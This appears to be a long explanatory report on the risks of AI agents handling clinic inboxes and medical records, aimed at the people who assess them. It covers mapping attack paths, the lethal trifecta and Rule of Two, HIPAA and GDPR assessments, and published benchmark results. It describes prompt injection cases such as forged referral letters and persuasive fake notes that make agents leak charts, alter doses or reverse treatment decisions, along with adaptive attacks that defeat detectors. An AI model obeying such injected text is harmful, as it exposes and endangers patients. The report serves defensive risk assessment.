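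The best evidence on workload comes from studies of AI scribes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no control group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes a stronger study, a randomised trial with 238 physicians in which two scribes each reduced task load. But across all the studies that paper reviewed, the results for burnout and time saved were compatible with no benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports a randomised trial in which note-writing time fell by about 9.5%, but the scribe made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct.

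Scribes do not need to read strangers' letters or send messages, so their benefits are only a weak reason to give an agent the riskier combination of access that an inbox requires. The argument for an inbox agent depends more on the rapid growth in patient messages and the harm when nobody answers them in time.

Patients also have a claim to use their own records as they choose, and a parent managing dozens of portals has good reason to do so. *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to users across the US in July and announced in November that it was extending the product to its personal agents. Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist, favours patients using ChatGPT Health if they show him the conversation, according to his interview in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT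 Health* (Benton, 2026).

An adult who understands that an assistant might leak her records should be free to use it anyway, just as she is free to carry a paper copy on the bus. Her right to take that risk is weaker for her relatives' details in the same file, and her choice does not entitle a clinic to take the risk on behalf of every patient.

### The case for waiting

When the US health department asked how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, urged it to "deprioritize" speed and protect patients first. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that many health AI systems are unfit for their purpose and lack safeguards, and that companies have strong incentives to collect as much personal data as possible. Every developer that trains a model on a hospital's records increases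 the number of people who could expose those records. EPIC gives the example of a Google project whose team tried to remove identifying details but missed X-rays that showed patients' jewellery.

Austria describes a lawsuit by Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT dismissed his symptoms before he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. His lawyers have asked the court to pause OpenAI's health products until independent auditors have examined them. Winters had not connected his medical records, so his case concerns bad advice rather than a leak.

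Prompt injection gives clinics another strong reason to delay adopting an agent, because they can adopt one later but cannot take back a leaked diagnosis. However, a clinic that waits for a complete fix may wait forever, and its staff may turn to unapproved tools in the meantime, a problem that most officials in Bettelheim's survey already report. A better policy is to set conditions that a supplier could meet and to start with tasks such as rebooking appointments, for which the agent needs no clinical notes. On present evidence, clinics should hold off on agents that read outside letters and full charts and send replies unsupervised.

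### Clinics with the most to gain and the least protection

Bettelheim writes that rural hospitals and clinics with tight budgets and overworked staff may need AI the most but could be especially vulnerable. A large hospital can pay people to test an agent and read its logs, but in a small practice this work may fall to a manager with other duties.

An agent saves the clinic staff time, while patients bear much of the harm if their data leaks. Patients may also benefit if they would otherwise wait three weeks for an answer. But those whose only nearby clinic uses an agent have little choice about accepting it, and in a small town, the person who receives a misdirected message may know the patient it concerns.

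It would be unfair to deny these patients a useful service, or to give them a less secure version of it, because their clinic is poor. Those who pay for the agent could also pay for its security. Several US states are spending federal rural health money on AI, and Bettelheim reports that Utah and Missouri are also focusing on risk management and security training. Without such help, a small clinic should choose an agent that can do less.

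### Blaming the person who approves

Suppliers and clinics often answer these worries by promising that a human will check the agent's work. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish regulator AEPD, warns that when something fails, organisations are tempted to blame this supervisor instead of the wider problems that made the failure possible. It accepts that supervisors need clear responsibilities, within limits, but their work cannot replace the organisation's duty to choose the agent carefully and design its use well.

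Suppose a nurse has an hour to approve 120 drafts, or 30 seconds for each. That is enough time to catch a rude sentence or an obviously wrong dose. To catch a forged referral, she would have to open the letter, doubt it and telephone the hospital. In an attack like EchoLeak, the data could leave while her screen displayed the draft, before she decided whether to approve it.

The AEPD also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. It says a supervisor needs authority to change the outcome, training, freedom from pressure, the relevant information, and enough time for each decision. A clinic can test its own arrangement by checking how often the nurse rejects a draft and how rejecting one affects her workload. If she cannot realistically reject drafts, her approval mainly allows the clinic to blame her for errors.

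### What a clinic can offer patients

Patients can at least be given a plain notice of AI use. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork, while patient advocates and ethicists wanted notice at the point of care, including when AI communicates through a patient portal. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* offers a compromise: one sentence for everybody, a 30-second summary of the system's purpose and limits, and a link to more detail.

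For an inbox agent, the notice should appear above the box where the patient types, because a notice in the reply would arrive after the agent had already read the message. It could read: "Software will read your message and parts of your record to write our reply. Someone could trick it into revealing your information, and we cannot rule this out completely." A clinic that is unwilling to tell patients about this risk should reconsider using the agent.

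An opt-out is harder to provide. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) hold that a patient has a strong claim to keep her data away from a model, but a weaker claim to have the clinic run a complete parallel service without AI. They also warn that people who refuse could receive second-class care. An inbox is one of the easier cases, because staff answered messages before the clinic introduced the agent and still have to when it breaks down.

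To be effective, the opt-out has to cover the messages a patient sends, letters about her and searches of her chart. The clinic should compare waiting times for patients who opt out and those who don't, since an opt-out that adds a week to every answer penalizes the patients who use it. Patients may also want to refuse only part of the service, for example by letting the agent book appointments but not read their psychiatric history. Where processing relies on consent, the AEPD suggests letting people choose by type of data, use and recipient, and change their minds later.

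The agent should have no access to the most sensitive notes, whatever the patient chooses, because many of them concern other people. NHS England's list of sensitive items is a good starting point. It includes safeguarding codes, histories of abuse, sexual history, substance misuse and family history of genetic illness. Practices already use screening software to find such entries before they give patients online access, but staff still have to review each result, which takes about two minutes per record on average. For a practice with 10,000 patients, that is more than 330 hours of work, so it makes sense to connect the agent to a small group of checked records first.

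Withholding information from the agent can harm patients. NHS England's list also includes certain medications, and an agent that cannot see them might wrongly tell a patient that ibuprofen is safe. NHS England also says that safeguarding concerns should be immediately obvious to everyone providing care. An agent unaware of Ella's situation, for example, might send a message that her husband will read. The clinic can have ordinary software check for these flags and, when it finds one, pass the patient's messages to staff without showing the agent why.

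## Assessing the risk before granting access

Before a clinic connects an agent to its records, it can work out how much damage a successful injection could do. It has to find out whose text the agent reads, which records the agent can open, and how the agent can send data out or change something, then trace how instructions injected into that text could lead the agent to expose data or make harmful changes. The clinic can do this without predicting whether the model would resist the injection.

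### Mapping the paths through an agent

The assessor starts by listing every source of text the agent reads and who can write to it. For the inbox agent, the obvious sources are patient messages and referral letters. It is easier to forget scanned faxes, text inside images, calendar invitations, the box where patients type their reason for a visit, and the tool descriptions that connector vendors write, which the model also reads. The list should also include any memory the agent keeps, and the chart, because staff file outside letters in it. For each source, the assessor should count everyone who is able to add text. Anybody who knows the clinic's fax number, for example, can put text in the fax queue.

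An agent can reach any record that its account has permission to open, including records it doesn't need for its task. An agent that answers patients' questions about their medication may be able to open every chart in the clinic if it uses a doctor's login. The assessor can check this by logging in with the agent's account and searching for a patient who hasn't sent a question.

The assessor also lists every way the agent can send data or change something. These include sending a reply, booking a visit, adding a note and requesting a refill. A screen that loads outside images can also send data out, as EchoLeak showed. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a study of how to track data through agents, also lists running code and writing files. For example, saving a summary to a shared folder exposes it outside the clinic if an outsider can open the folder.

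The assessor then takes each source in turn and asks which records the agent could open after reading it, and which exits it could still use. For the clinic's agent, the paths include these:

| Hostile text arrives in | The agent could then reach | Exit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faxed referral letter | Any chart its account can open | Outgoing message | A stranger receives another patient's chart |
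| A patient's message | That patient's chart | Medication list | A false dose enters the record |
| An outside letter filed months ago | The same patient's chart | Reply to the patient | The patient gets wrong advice |
| A web page about a drug | Whatever the agent has already read for the task | Address that the staff screen loads | Details leak while a nurse reads the draft |
| A connector's tool description | Data the agent gives to the tool | The vendor's servers | A company without a contract receives patient data |

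A path can also run through several agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which proposes running agents on a secure operating system core, describes teams in which one agent hands subtasks to another. The path is still open if the agent that reads letters can't send mail but can ask a second agent to send it.

HHS recommends that every organisation subject to HIPAA do a similar exercise, identifying how electronic PHI enters, flows through and leaves its systems. The resulting map is a useful start, but it shows only where patient data goes. Hostile text can arrive in something that contains no patient data, such as a drug company's newsletter, so the assessor has to add those sources.

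### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A full map may contain dozens of paths, and two simple rules help pick out the worst. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the access provides data to steal, and the external communication delivers that data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove.

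Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the way data gets out, but Willison points out that they can't protect customers who combine tools themselves. A clinic might do this without noticing. Connecting an agent to an ordinary mailbox can give it all three capabilities at once, because it can then read messages from strangers, read private correspondence, and send email.

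The trifecta covers only the theft of data, so it wouldn't flag an agent that obeys a forged letter and changes a dose. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

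Changing state means altering something, such as a booking or a record. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. An agent may switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. For example, it could look up a drug's side effects on the web, lose its outside connection, and then open the patient's chart.

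The AEPD adopted the rule in its February 2026 guidance as a minimum that organisations must always meet. Its example of a forbidden design is very close to the clinic's agent: it answers email automatically, reads messages that nobody has checked, and has unrestricted access to sensitive information. The AEPD permits three pairings, each with a condition:

| The agent combines | Condition |
|---|---|
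| Untrusted content and sensitive data | It takes no automatic action, inside or outside the organisation, without human supervision |
| Sensitive data and automatic actions | The organisation can guarantee the integrity and security of the information involved |
| Untrusted content and automatic actions | It has no access to sensitive information or personal data |

The inbox agent fails because it has all three properties and no supervision. A tool like the one at BJC and WashU, where staff review every draft, fits the first row as long as the screen showing the draft loads no external content.

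The AEPD also warns that the Rule of Two is only a general minimum focused on cybersecurity. Data protection law also requires accurate and up-to-date information, data minimisation, and extra limits on automated actions that use special category data or affect children. For example, an agent that drafts replies for staff could satisfy the rule while reading ten years of counselling notes it doesn't need.

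### Criticism of the Rule of Two

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property can therefore act freely only where it can do no serious damage, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

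Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it leaves few real uses for that pairing. For example, an agent that reads patients' messages and books appointments has all three properties, even with no access to charts. The booking system is itself sensitive, because an injected instruction could make the agent cancel a week of chemotherapy visits.

Meta also doesn't specify whether "change state" includes writing to the agent's own persistent memory. In its email example, the AEPD counts changes to long-term memory as automatic actions. This stricter reading is better for a clinic, because Zhang and colleagues planted false memories with a single email.

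The Rule of Two has a bigger gap in medicine. Meta cautions that following it doesn't protect against "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. In most offices a wrong summary is probably a minor outcome, but a summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill someone. An agent that reads outside letters and summarises charts for doctors, but can't send anything or write to any system, satisfies the rule and can still make this mistake.

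Clinics will also find it hard to give an agent both sensitive data and automatic actions, because that pairing depends on keeping untrusted content out. Meta suggests accepting email only from trusted senders, or filtering data by its author. A clinic that filtered its incoming mail would still have years of outsiders' letters in its charts, and staff may have copied parts of them into notes under their own names, which a filter by author would miss. Almost any agent that reads the free text in a chart is therefore reading untrusted content.

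*Taming AI Agents with seL4* calls the Rule of Two a rule of thumb, which seems about right. A clinic can use the rule to quickly identify designs it should reject or supervise, but a design that passes isn't necessarily acceptable. Willison still sees a strong case that the rule is the best practical advice available while there is no dependable defence against prompt injection.

### What a HIPAA risk analysis requires

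US clinics have to assess the risk under the HIPAA Security Rule, which requires covered entities and business associates to conduct an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the electronic protected health information they hold. An analysis that considers only leaks is incomplete, because a false dose in the medication list is a failure of integrity and a stalled inbox is a failure of availability.

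HHS (2010) lets organisations choose their own method of risk analysis but requires certain elements. The organisation must identify where its electronic PHI is, document the threats and vulnerabilities it can reasonably anticipate, and assess its existing safeguards. It must then estimate how likely each threat is to exploit each vulnerability and how bad the result would be, assign a level of risk, and list corrective actions. A clinic could hardly argue that it had no reason to anticipate prompt injection, given the many public demonstrations and official warnings.

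HHS also advises organisations to analyse risks while planning new technology, which for an agent means before anyone connects it. A small practice can start with the Security Risk Assessment Tool that HHS helped develop, then add its own map of the agent's paths.

Averaging likelihood and impact, which HHS gives as an example of how an organisation might set the level of risk, works badly for agents. Suppose a clinic scores both from 1 to 5. If a leak of every chart seems very unlikely, it would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, an average of 3. A moderately likely, moderately harmful mix-up in appointments would also average 3. The clinic should consider the leak separately, because it could not recover from it as it could from the mix-up.

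HHS's definition of risk also focuses on the organisation's legal liability and damage to its mission. Telling a husband that his wife has reported abuse might count for very little under this definition. A clinic can and should score the harm to patients too.

HHS enforces this duty. In June 2026 it announced a $450,000 settlement with the employee health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware attack that potentially affected 10,023 people. Investigators found that the plan had potentially broken the law by not conducting an adequate risk analysis before the attack. The settlement was the 14th in HHS's risk analysis enforcement programme. The case did not involve an AI agent, but a clinic that skipped the analysis would be in a similar position after a prompt injection. The planned revision of the Security Rule would also require technology inventories and maps of electronic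 PHI, according to Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026), so mapping an agent now is unlikely to be wasted work.

### When Europe requires an impact assessment

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The UK GDPR has the same requirement. The article makes a DPIA mandatory in three situations in particular:

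- large-scale processing of special category data, such as health records, or of data about criminal convictions;
- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place.

A hospital that gives an agent access to its patients' charts clearly falls under the rule on special category data. A doctor working alone may not, because the GDPR's introductory text says that an individual physician's processing of patient data should not count as large-scale. But the three situations are only examples, and European regulators advise a DPIA in most cases where two of their nine signs of high risk are present. The inbox agent shows at least three, because it applies new technology to sensitive data about vulnerable people. A doctor working alone would therefore be wise to do a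 DPIA too.

The AEPD considers that using an agent doesn't by itself make a DPIA compulsory, because the need depends on the processing and the type of agent. A clinic might need one for an agent that answers medical questions but not for one that orders printer paper. If the clinic already has a DPIA for its messaging system, it should review that assessment when it adds the agent.

A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address them. To show necessity, the clinic must explain why it needs an agent that reads full charts when a simpler one could book appointments and pass medical questions to staff. A HIPAA risk analysis has no close equivalent to this requirement. The controller must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate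 seek the views of the people affected, which a clinic could do by asking a patient group.

If the risk would remain high despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend this by six. Nobody can remove the risk of prompt injection completely, so a clinic that can't reduce the possible damage by limiting the agent's access may have to consult the regulator before it can lawfully begin.

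An assessor can use the same map of paths for the DPIA and the security assessment. The AEPD accepts that an organisation may analyse different kinds of risk separately but says it must coordinate the measures against them. Otherwise, a security team might keep every prompt for a year to investigate attacks, while the privacy team promises patients that the clinic deletes prompts after a month.

### An illustrative calculation

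Suppose that 500 hostile documents reach the clinic's agent and that each has a 0.5% chance of success. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for any clinic. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

If a clinic's agent reads 500 hostile documents and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the clinic should expect about 2.5 successful injections. Even with 139 hostile documents, at least one success is more likely than not.

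The damage depends on how much the agent can reach. If each success exposes only the record in use, the clinic loses at most about 2.5 records on average. If the agent can reach 200,000 records, one success may expose them all, and the average loss could be as high as 184,000. The table compares these results with those for a better model that attackers deceive only a tenth as often:

| | 0.5% chance per document | 0.05% chance per document |
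|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 92% | 22% |
| Average loss if each success exposes one record | Up to 2.5 records | Up to 0.25 records |
| Average loss if one success exposes everything | Up to about 184,000 records | Up to about 44,000 records |

When the agent can access every record, using the better model reduces the average loss only about fourfold, because one successful attack can compromise them all. Limiting the agent to one record at a time reduces the average loss more than 70,000-fold, even with the weaker model. This comparison holds for a wide range of figures, so a clinic can use it to choose between designs without knowing how often attacks will occur. The limit gives less protection to the patient whose chart is open, who could still receive the wrong dose.

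The 92% figure depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that all 500 documents are copies of one letter, and that the model has a 0.5% chance of obeying every copy and otherwise obeys none. The chance of at least one success is then only 0.5%, but the average number of successes is still 2.5, because all 500 attempts succeed in the bad case.

Attackers who adapt make the risk worse. Someone with access to the same product can test letters on it and send the clinic only the one that works, so the 0.5% no longer applies to what the clinic receives. They can also reuse that letter against other patients' charts or other clinics. Willison describes research in which adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. He has long argued that 99% is a failing grade in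 security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. A clinic should therefore treat a low rate from a fixed set of test attacks as optimistic and plan for at least one successful attack.

### Signs of a poor assessment

Omissions often reveal a weak assessment. If it lists the EHR as a single trusted source, the assessor has probably overlooked the free-text fields and scanned letters inside it. The AEPD warns in particular about giving agents access to stores of unorganised information, where they may pick up obsolete facts, or details about other people from emails and meeting minutes.

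An assessment can just as easily omit the agent's memory. The AEPD describes a customer service agent that stores personal data from every case in one shared memory, which could let a customer use injected text to extract another person's information. An assessment of a clinic's agent should therefore state what the agent remembers, for how long, and whether anything carries over between patients. If the supplier can't answer, the assessor should record that as a risk.

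The AEPD describes slow leaks, in which someone asks many harmless-looking questions and combines the partial answers. Some assessments miss these leaks because they consider only whether a single message could contain a whole record. No individual reply would look like a breach, so the assessor has to consider what one person could learn over weeks.

A completed checklist is not enough to assess the risk. HHS's *Risk Analyses vs. Gap Analyses* (2018) distinguishes a risk analysis from a gap analysis, which compares an organisation's safeguards with a list of requirements. HHS includes a sample table that rates policies as "compliant" or "not compliant", and explains that such a table may not satisfy the law because it doesn't identify the risks to the data. A clinic's table might record that the supplier has signed a business associate agreement and that staff have had training. Both could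 be true even if a malicious prompt could make the agent send patients' charts to an outsider.

The assessment should also name the model, tools and permissions it covers, because any of them can change. PromptArmor found that connectors often change within weeks, so an assessment that is several months old may no longer describe the agent in use. The clinic needs to decide in advance which changes require a new assessment, and these should always include new tools and wider access.

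A reviewer can test a finished assessment by picking a scanned fax from last week and asking the assessment's author who could have sent it, which charts the agent could open after reading it, and where the agent could send what it found. An author who has mapped these paths should be able to answer within a few minutes.

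## Model resistance, filters and how to test them

Developers try to keep injected text from working by training the model to resist it or by adding filters around the model. Anthropic has published attack success rates from 0% to 91% for its 2026 models, so a buyer needs to know what each figure measures.

### Ranking instructions and marking text

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source, a method it calls the instruction hierarchy. It trains them on examples in which lower-ranked text, such as a web page, conflicts with higher-ranked text, and rewards them for following the higher-ranked text. Developments Today's *The Agent Security Challenge* describes this as the first of several overlapping layers that OpenAI uses to protect agents. OpenAI uses several layers because any one of them can fail.

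The training helps most when instructions clearly conflict. If the clinic forbids sending charts to new addresses and a letter asks for that, the model has a rule to apply. But a clinic that tells its agent to act on referral letters has approved their requests in advance, so a forged letter may not conflict with any of the clinic's instructions. A false guideline is also difficult because it contains no instruction for the model to rank.

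Suppliers can also put delimiters around untrusted text such as a letter, warn the model that the text could contain instructions, or repeat the task after it. These measures cost almost nothing and require no retraining, so suppliers have little excuse for leaving them out. However, they had little effect in most of the medical tests described below.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a second model, that looks for injected text or its effects. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores a passage as injected or not. DataSentinel gives a model the passage along with a task with a known answer, and treats a wrong answer as a sign that the passage contains instructions. PromptArmor, a method that shares its name with the security company, uses a model to find injected text, then removes it.

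Some detectors examine the agent's actions instead. MELON flags a tool call that the agent still makes when the user's task is hidden, since a document the agent read probably prompted the call. This might work badly for an inbox agent, because a legitimate letter asking for a repeat blood test could trigger the same alarm.

Anthropic describes a combination of the two approaches in its September 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Probes inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in a setting called auto mode a classifier also blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack has to defeat both, which is a real advantage, but a smaller one if the attacks that fool one tend to fool the other.

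### Results against fixed attacks

The same card includes results from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that holds public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks by contestants, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

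An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt. With 15 attempts, the chance was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most of the other companies' models in the comparison, it was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, where the attacker's chance of success was 4.1%. No attack succeeded when it worked through tools, which is how an inbox agent mostly works.

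Anthropic published this comparison itself, but the test conditions do not obviously favour its models. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had some.

The figures for OpenAI's models come from its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections. Cross also cites an analysis of the card by the blog CellCog, which puts resistance to indirect injection at 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded against Sol, and one in 24 against Luna. A supplier that quotes only the 99.99% is giving the clinic the wrong number, because letters and messages reach an inbox agent indirectly.

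OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 models showed a similar gap. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security, reports that they scored near-perfectly against known attacks on connectors, but between 89.7% and 94.6% on a harder test involving search and tool calls. OpenAI's tests differ from Gray Swan's, so these scores cannot show whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's.

All these models already have successors. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November system card for its newest models, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same month. The clinic should ask for results on the exact version it will run.

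### Attackers who adapt

A developer can adjust a defence until it stops every attack in a fixed test, but real attackers then change their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) let attackers adapt to 12 published defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. The team used software to search for more effective text, trained models to produce attacks, and had people try by hand. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, as Willison described.

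*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight of the tested defences against indirect injection. In the paper's own tests of web agents, the attacker can revise an attack for up to ten rounds, using whatever the agent or its defence returns, including the defence's explanations. This suggests that a clinic's agent should not tell a sender why it rejected a letter.

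Gray Swan's tests for Anthropic show how much attack success depends on the strength of the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models were set to reason before answering.

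| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked fairly safe on the first test, but almost every attack succeeded on the second. The probes then blocked most attacks, though an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

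Fable 5.1's results are hard to interpret because Anthropic's system passes a request to an older model when a classifier suspects that it is a dangerous request about cybersecurity or biology. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through that older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may therefore be much more resistant than the table suggests, although the classifier could also have passed the most dangerous attacks to the older model. Medical text might set off the biology classifier too, so a clinic should ask which model takes over and how often this happens with ordinary patient messages.

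Attacks succeeded less often in other settings. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through the screen, a similar attacker succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode on.

Anthropic considers the coding tests deliberately harsh, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk discovery with each attempt. This is a fair point about an attacker who targets a single clinic, but it is weaker for an agent that many clinics use, because attackers can practise on their own copy. The attacks in the browser test were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and some still worked on its successors when the safeguards were off. Clinics therefore also need access limits that hold even when an injection succeeds.

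### Injected text that reads like a clinical note

Those tests measure whether an agent takes a forbidden action. In October 2026, Sakib and colleagues instead studied medical decisions, using injected text that often resembled an ordinary note.

One study tested two systems in which several AI agents discuss a case. MDAgents rates each case's complexity and assigns it to one clinician agent or a team. In MedAgents, a group of specialist agents discusses each case until they agree. Both systems ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, and MDAgents also ran on Llama-3.3-70B. The study also tested single models for comparison. The cases came from MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, and from MedMisBench and MPIB, which test how models handle misleading medical text.

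The main experiment used 591 MedQA questions. Each record ended with an added passage that argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage tested, two gave the model an instruction and six used persuasion, for example by attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice.

Discussion among agents did not reliably protect against attacks. With Llama, attacks succeeded in 61% of cases against MDAgents and 52% against a single model. With Qwen, the rates were 27% for MDAgents, 22% for MedAgents and 29% for a single model. Agents can outvote one that makes a mistake, but here they had all read the same false passage. With Llama, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. If a clinic has a second agent review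 the first one's drafts, the review is not an independent check when both agents read the same letter.

Sakib and colleagues then compared seven existing defences with one of their own. These are the attack success rates on MedQA for MDAgents:

| Defence | With Qwen | With Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Written warning | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
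| Delimiters around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection | Not applicable | 54.7% |
| Checking judgments against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The detectors' averages hide a sharp difference between attacks that give the model an instruction and attacks that try to persuade it. PromptGuard 2 stopped all of the first kind and none of the second. PromptArmor, the best of the seven detectors, flagged none of the injected texts from MedMisBench or MPIB. These detectors look for commands aimed at a model, but the persuasive passages read like the assessments and recommendations in any chart, and their wording doesn't show whether a specialist wrote them.

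Training a model to ignore instructions in the record did not solve this problem either. Using Meta-SecAlign, a model trained this way, also reduced MDAgents' accuracy on records without an attack from 81% to 62%.

### Checking judgments against the patient's findings

In one of the study's examples, a newborn exposed to HIV needed preventive treatment, and MDAgents recommended it. After the researchers added a note citing expert consensus, the system recommended only reassurance. But when the researchers showed models such injected passages separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported them, the models rejected 84% to 89% of those that had changed a decision.

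Their defence makes this check routine. After the system gives an answer, a small model labels each sentence in the record as either a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction. A second model looks for judgments that support the answer or rule out an alternative. If it finds none, the answer stands. Otherwise, it compares each judgment with the findings and its own medical knowledge, removes any judgment these don't support, and the system answers again.

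Separating the two kinds of sentence prevents a false note from being used as evidence for itself. In a smaller test without this step, the false expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

The full method reduced attack success on MedQA to 4–7% for every system and changed accuracy on records without an attack by less than one percentage point. It worked less well on MPIB, where the share of harmful answers fell from 27–34% to 12–20%.

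Adaptive attacks weakened this defence too. An attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the system's answers succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. At the prices the team used, the check costs about $2 per 1,000 records, so cost is a weak reason for a supplier to reject it.

The method can also remove true information, which is a more serious drawback. When the team added a correct specialist note to the MedQA records, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98% without the defence, but only to 93% with it. On the hardest set of questions, the defence reduced accuracy with a true note from 83% to 52%. The checker discards advice it can't confirm, so it is most likely to remove a specialist's letter when the model lacks the specialist's knowledge. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker access to trusted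 clinical sources.

The defence also does not check whether the recorded findings are true, so a forged laboratory result would pass, and a false dose already in the medication list might too. Exam questions are much shorter and tidier than real charts, and the team tested no commercial models.

The experiments measured altered decisions, not leaks. The systems answered clinical questions and could not send records to anyone. An injected request to forward records can leave medical decisions unchanged, so this defence might have nothing to check. A supplier that cites the 4–7% figure as evidence that its agent protects confidentiality is misusing the result.

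### What to ask about a supplier's test

Few clinics can run experiments like these, but any clinic can ask a supplier how it tested the agent.

| Question | What a useful test includes |
|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | Referral letters, scanned faxes, patient messages and long charts, with false medical statements as well as commands |
| Whose records did it use? | Synthetic patients, each with an invented detail that testers can search for wherever data could leave |
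| What counted as a successful attack? | Leaks, altered advice or records, and unanswered messages, each counted separately |
| How hard did the attackers try? | Many attempts at each scenario, by attackers who saw the results and could adapt |
| What exactly was under test? | The whole product, with the clinic's tools and any model that can take over, and results with the filters on and off |
| How often did filters block honest documents? | A rate measured on realistic letters, and an account of what happens to a blocked one |
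| When will the supplier test again? | Before any change of model, filter or tool reaches the clinic |

Testers should check what left the system or changed in it, because an agent's reply can look normal after a leak. They should also look for injected text in the agent's own messages and notes. Cross describes simulations in which OpenAI's testers found attacks that made agents copy the injected text into email replies and files, where other agents could read it. If a clinic's agent did this, it could pass an attack to the hospital it writes to.

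If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 1,000 all fail, it could be as high as about 0.3%.

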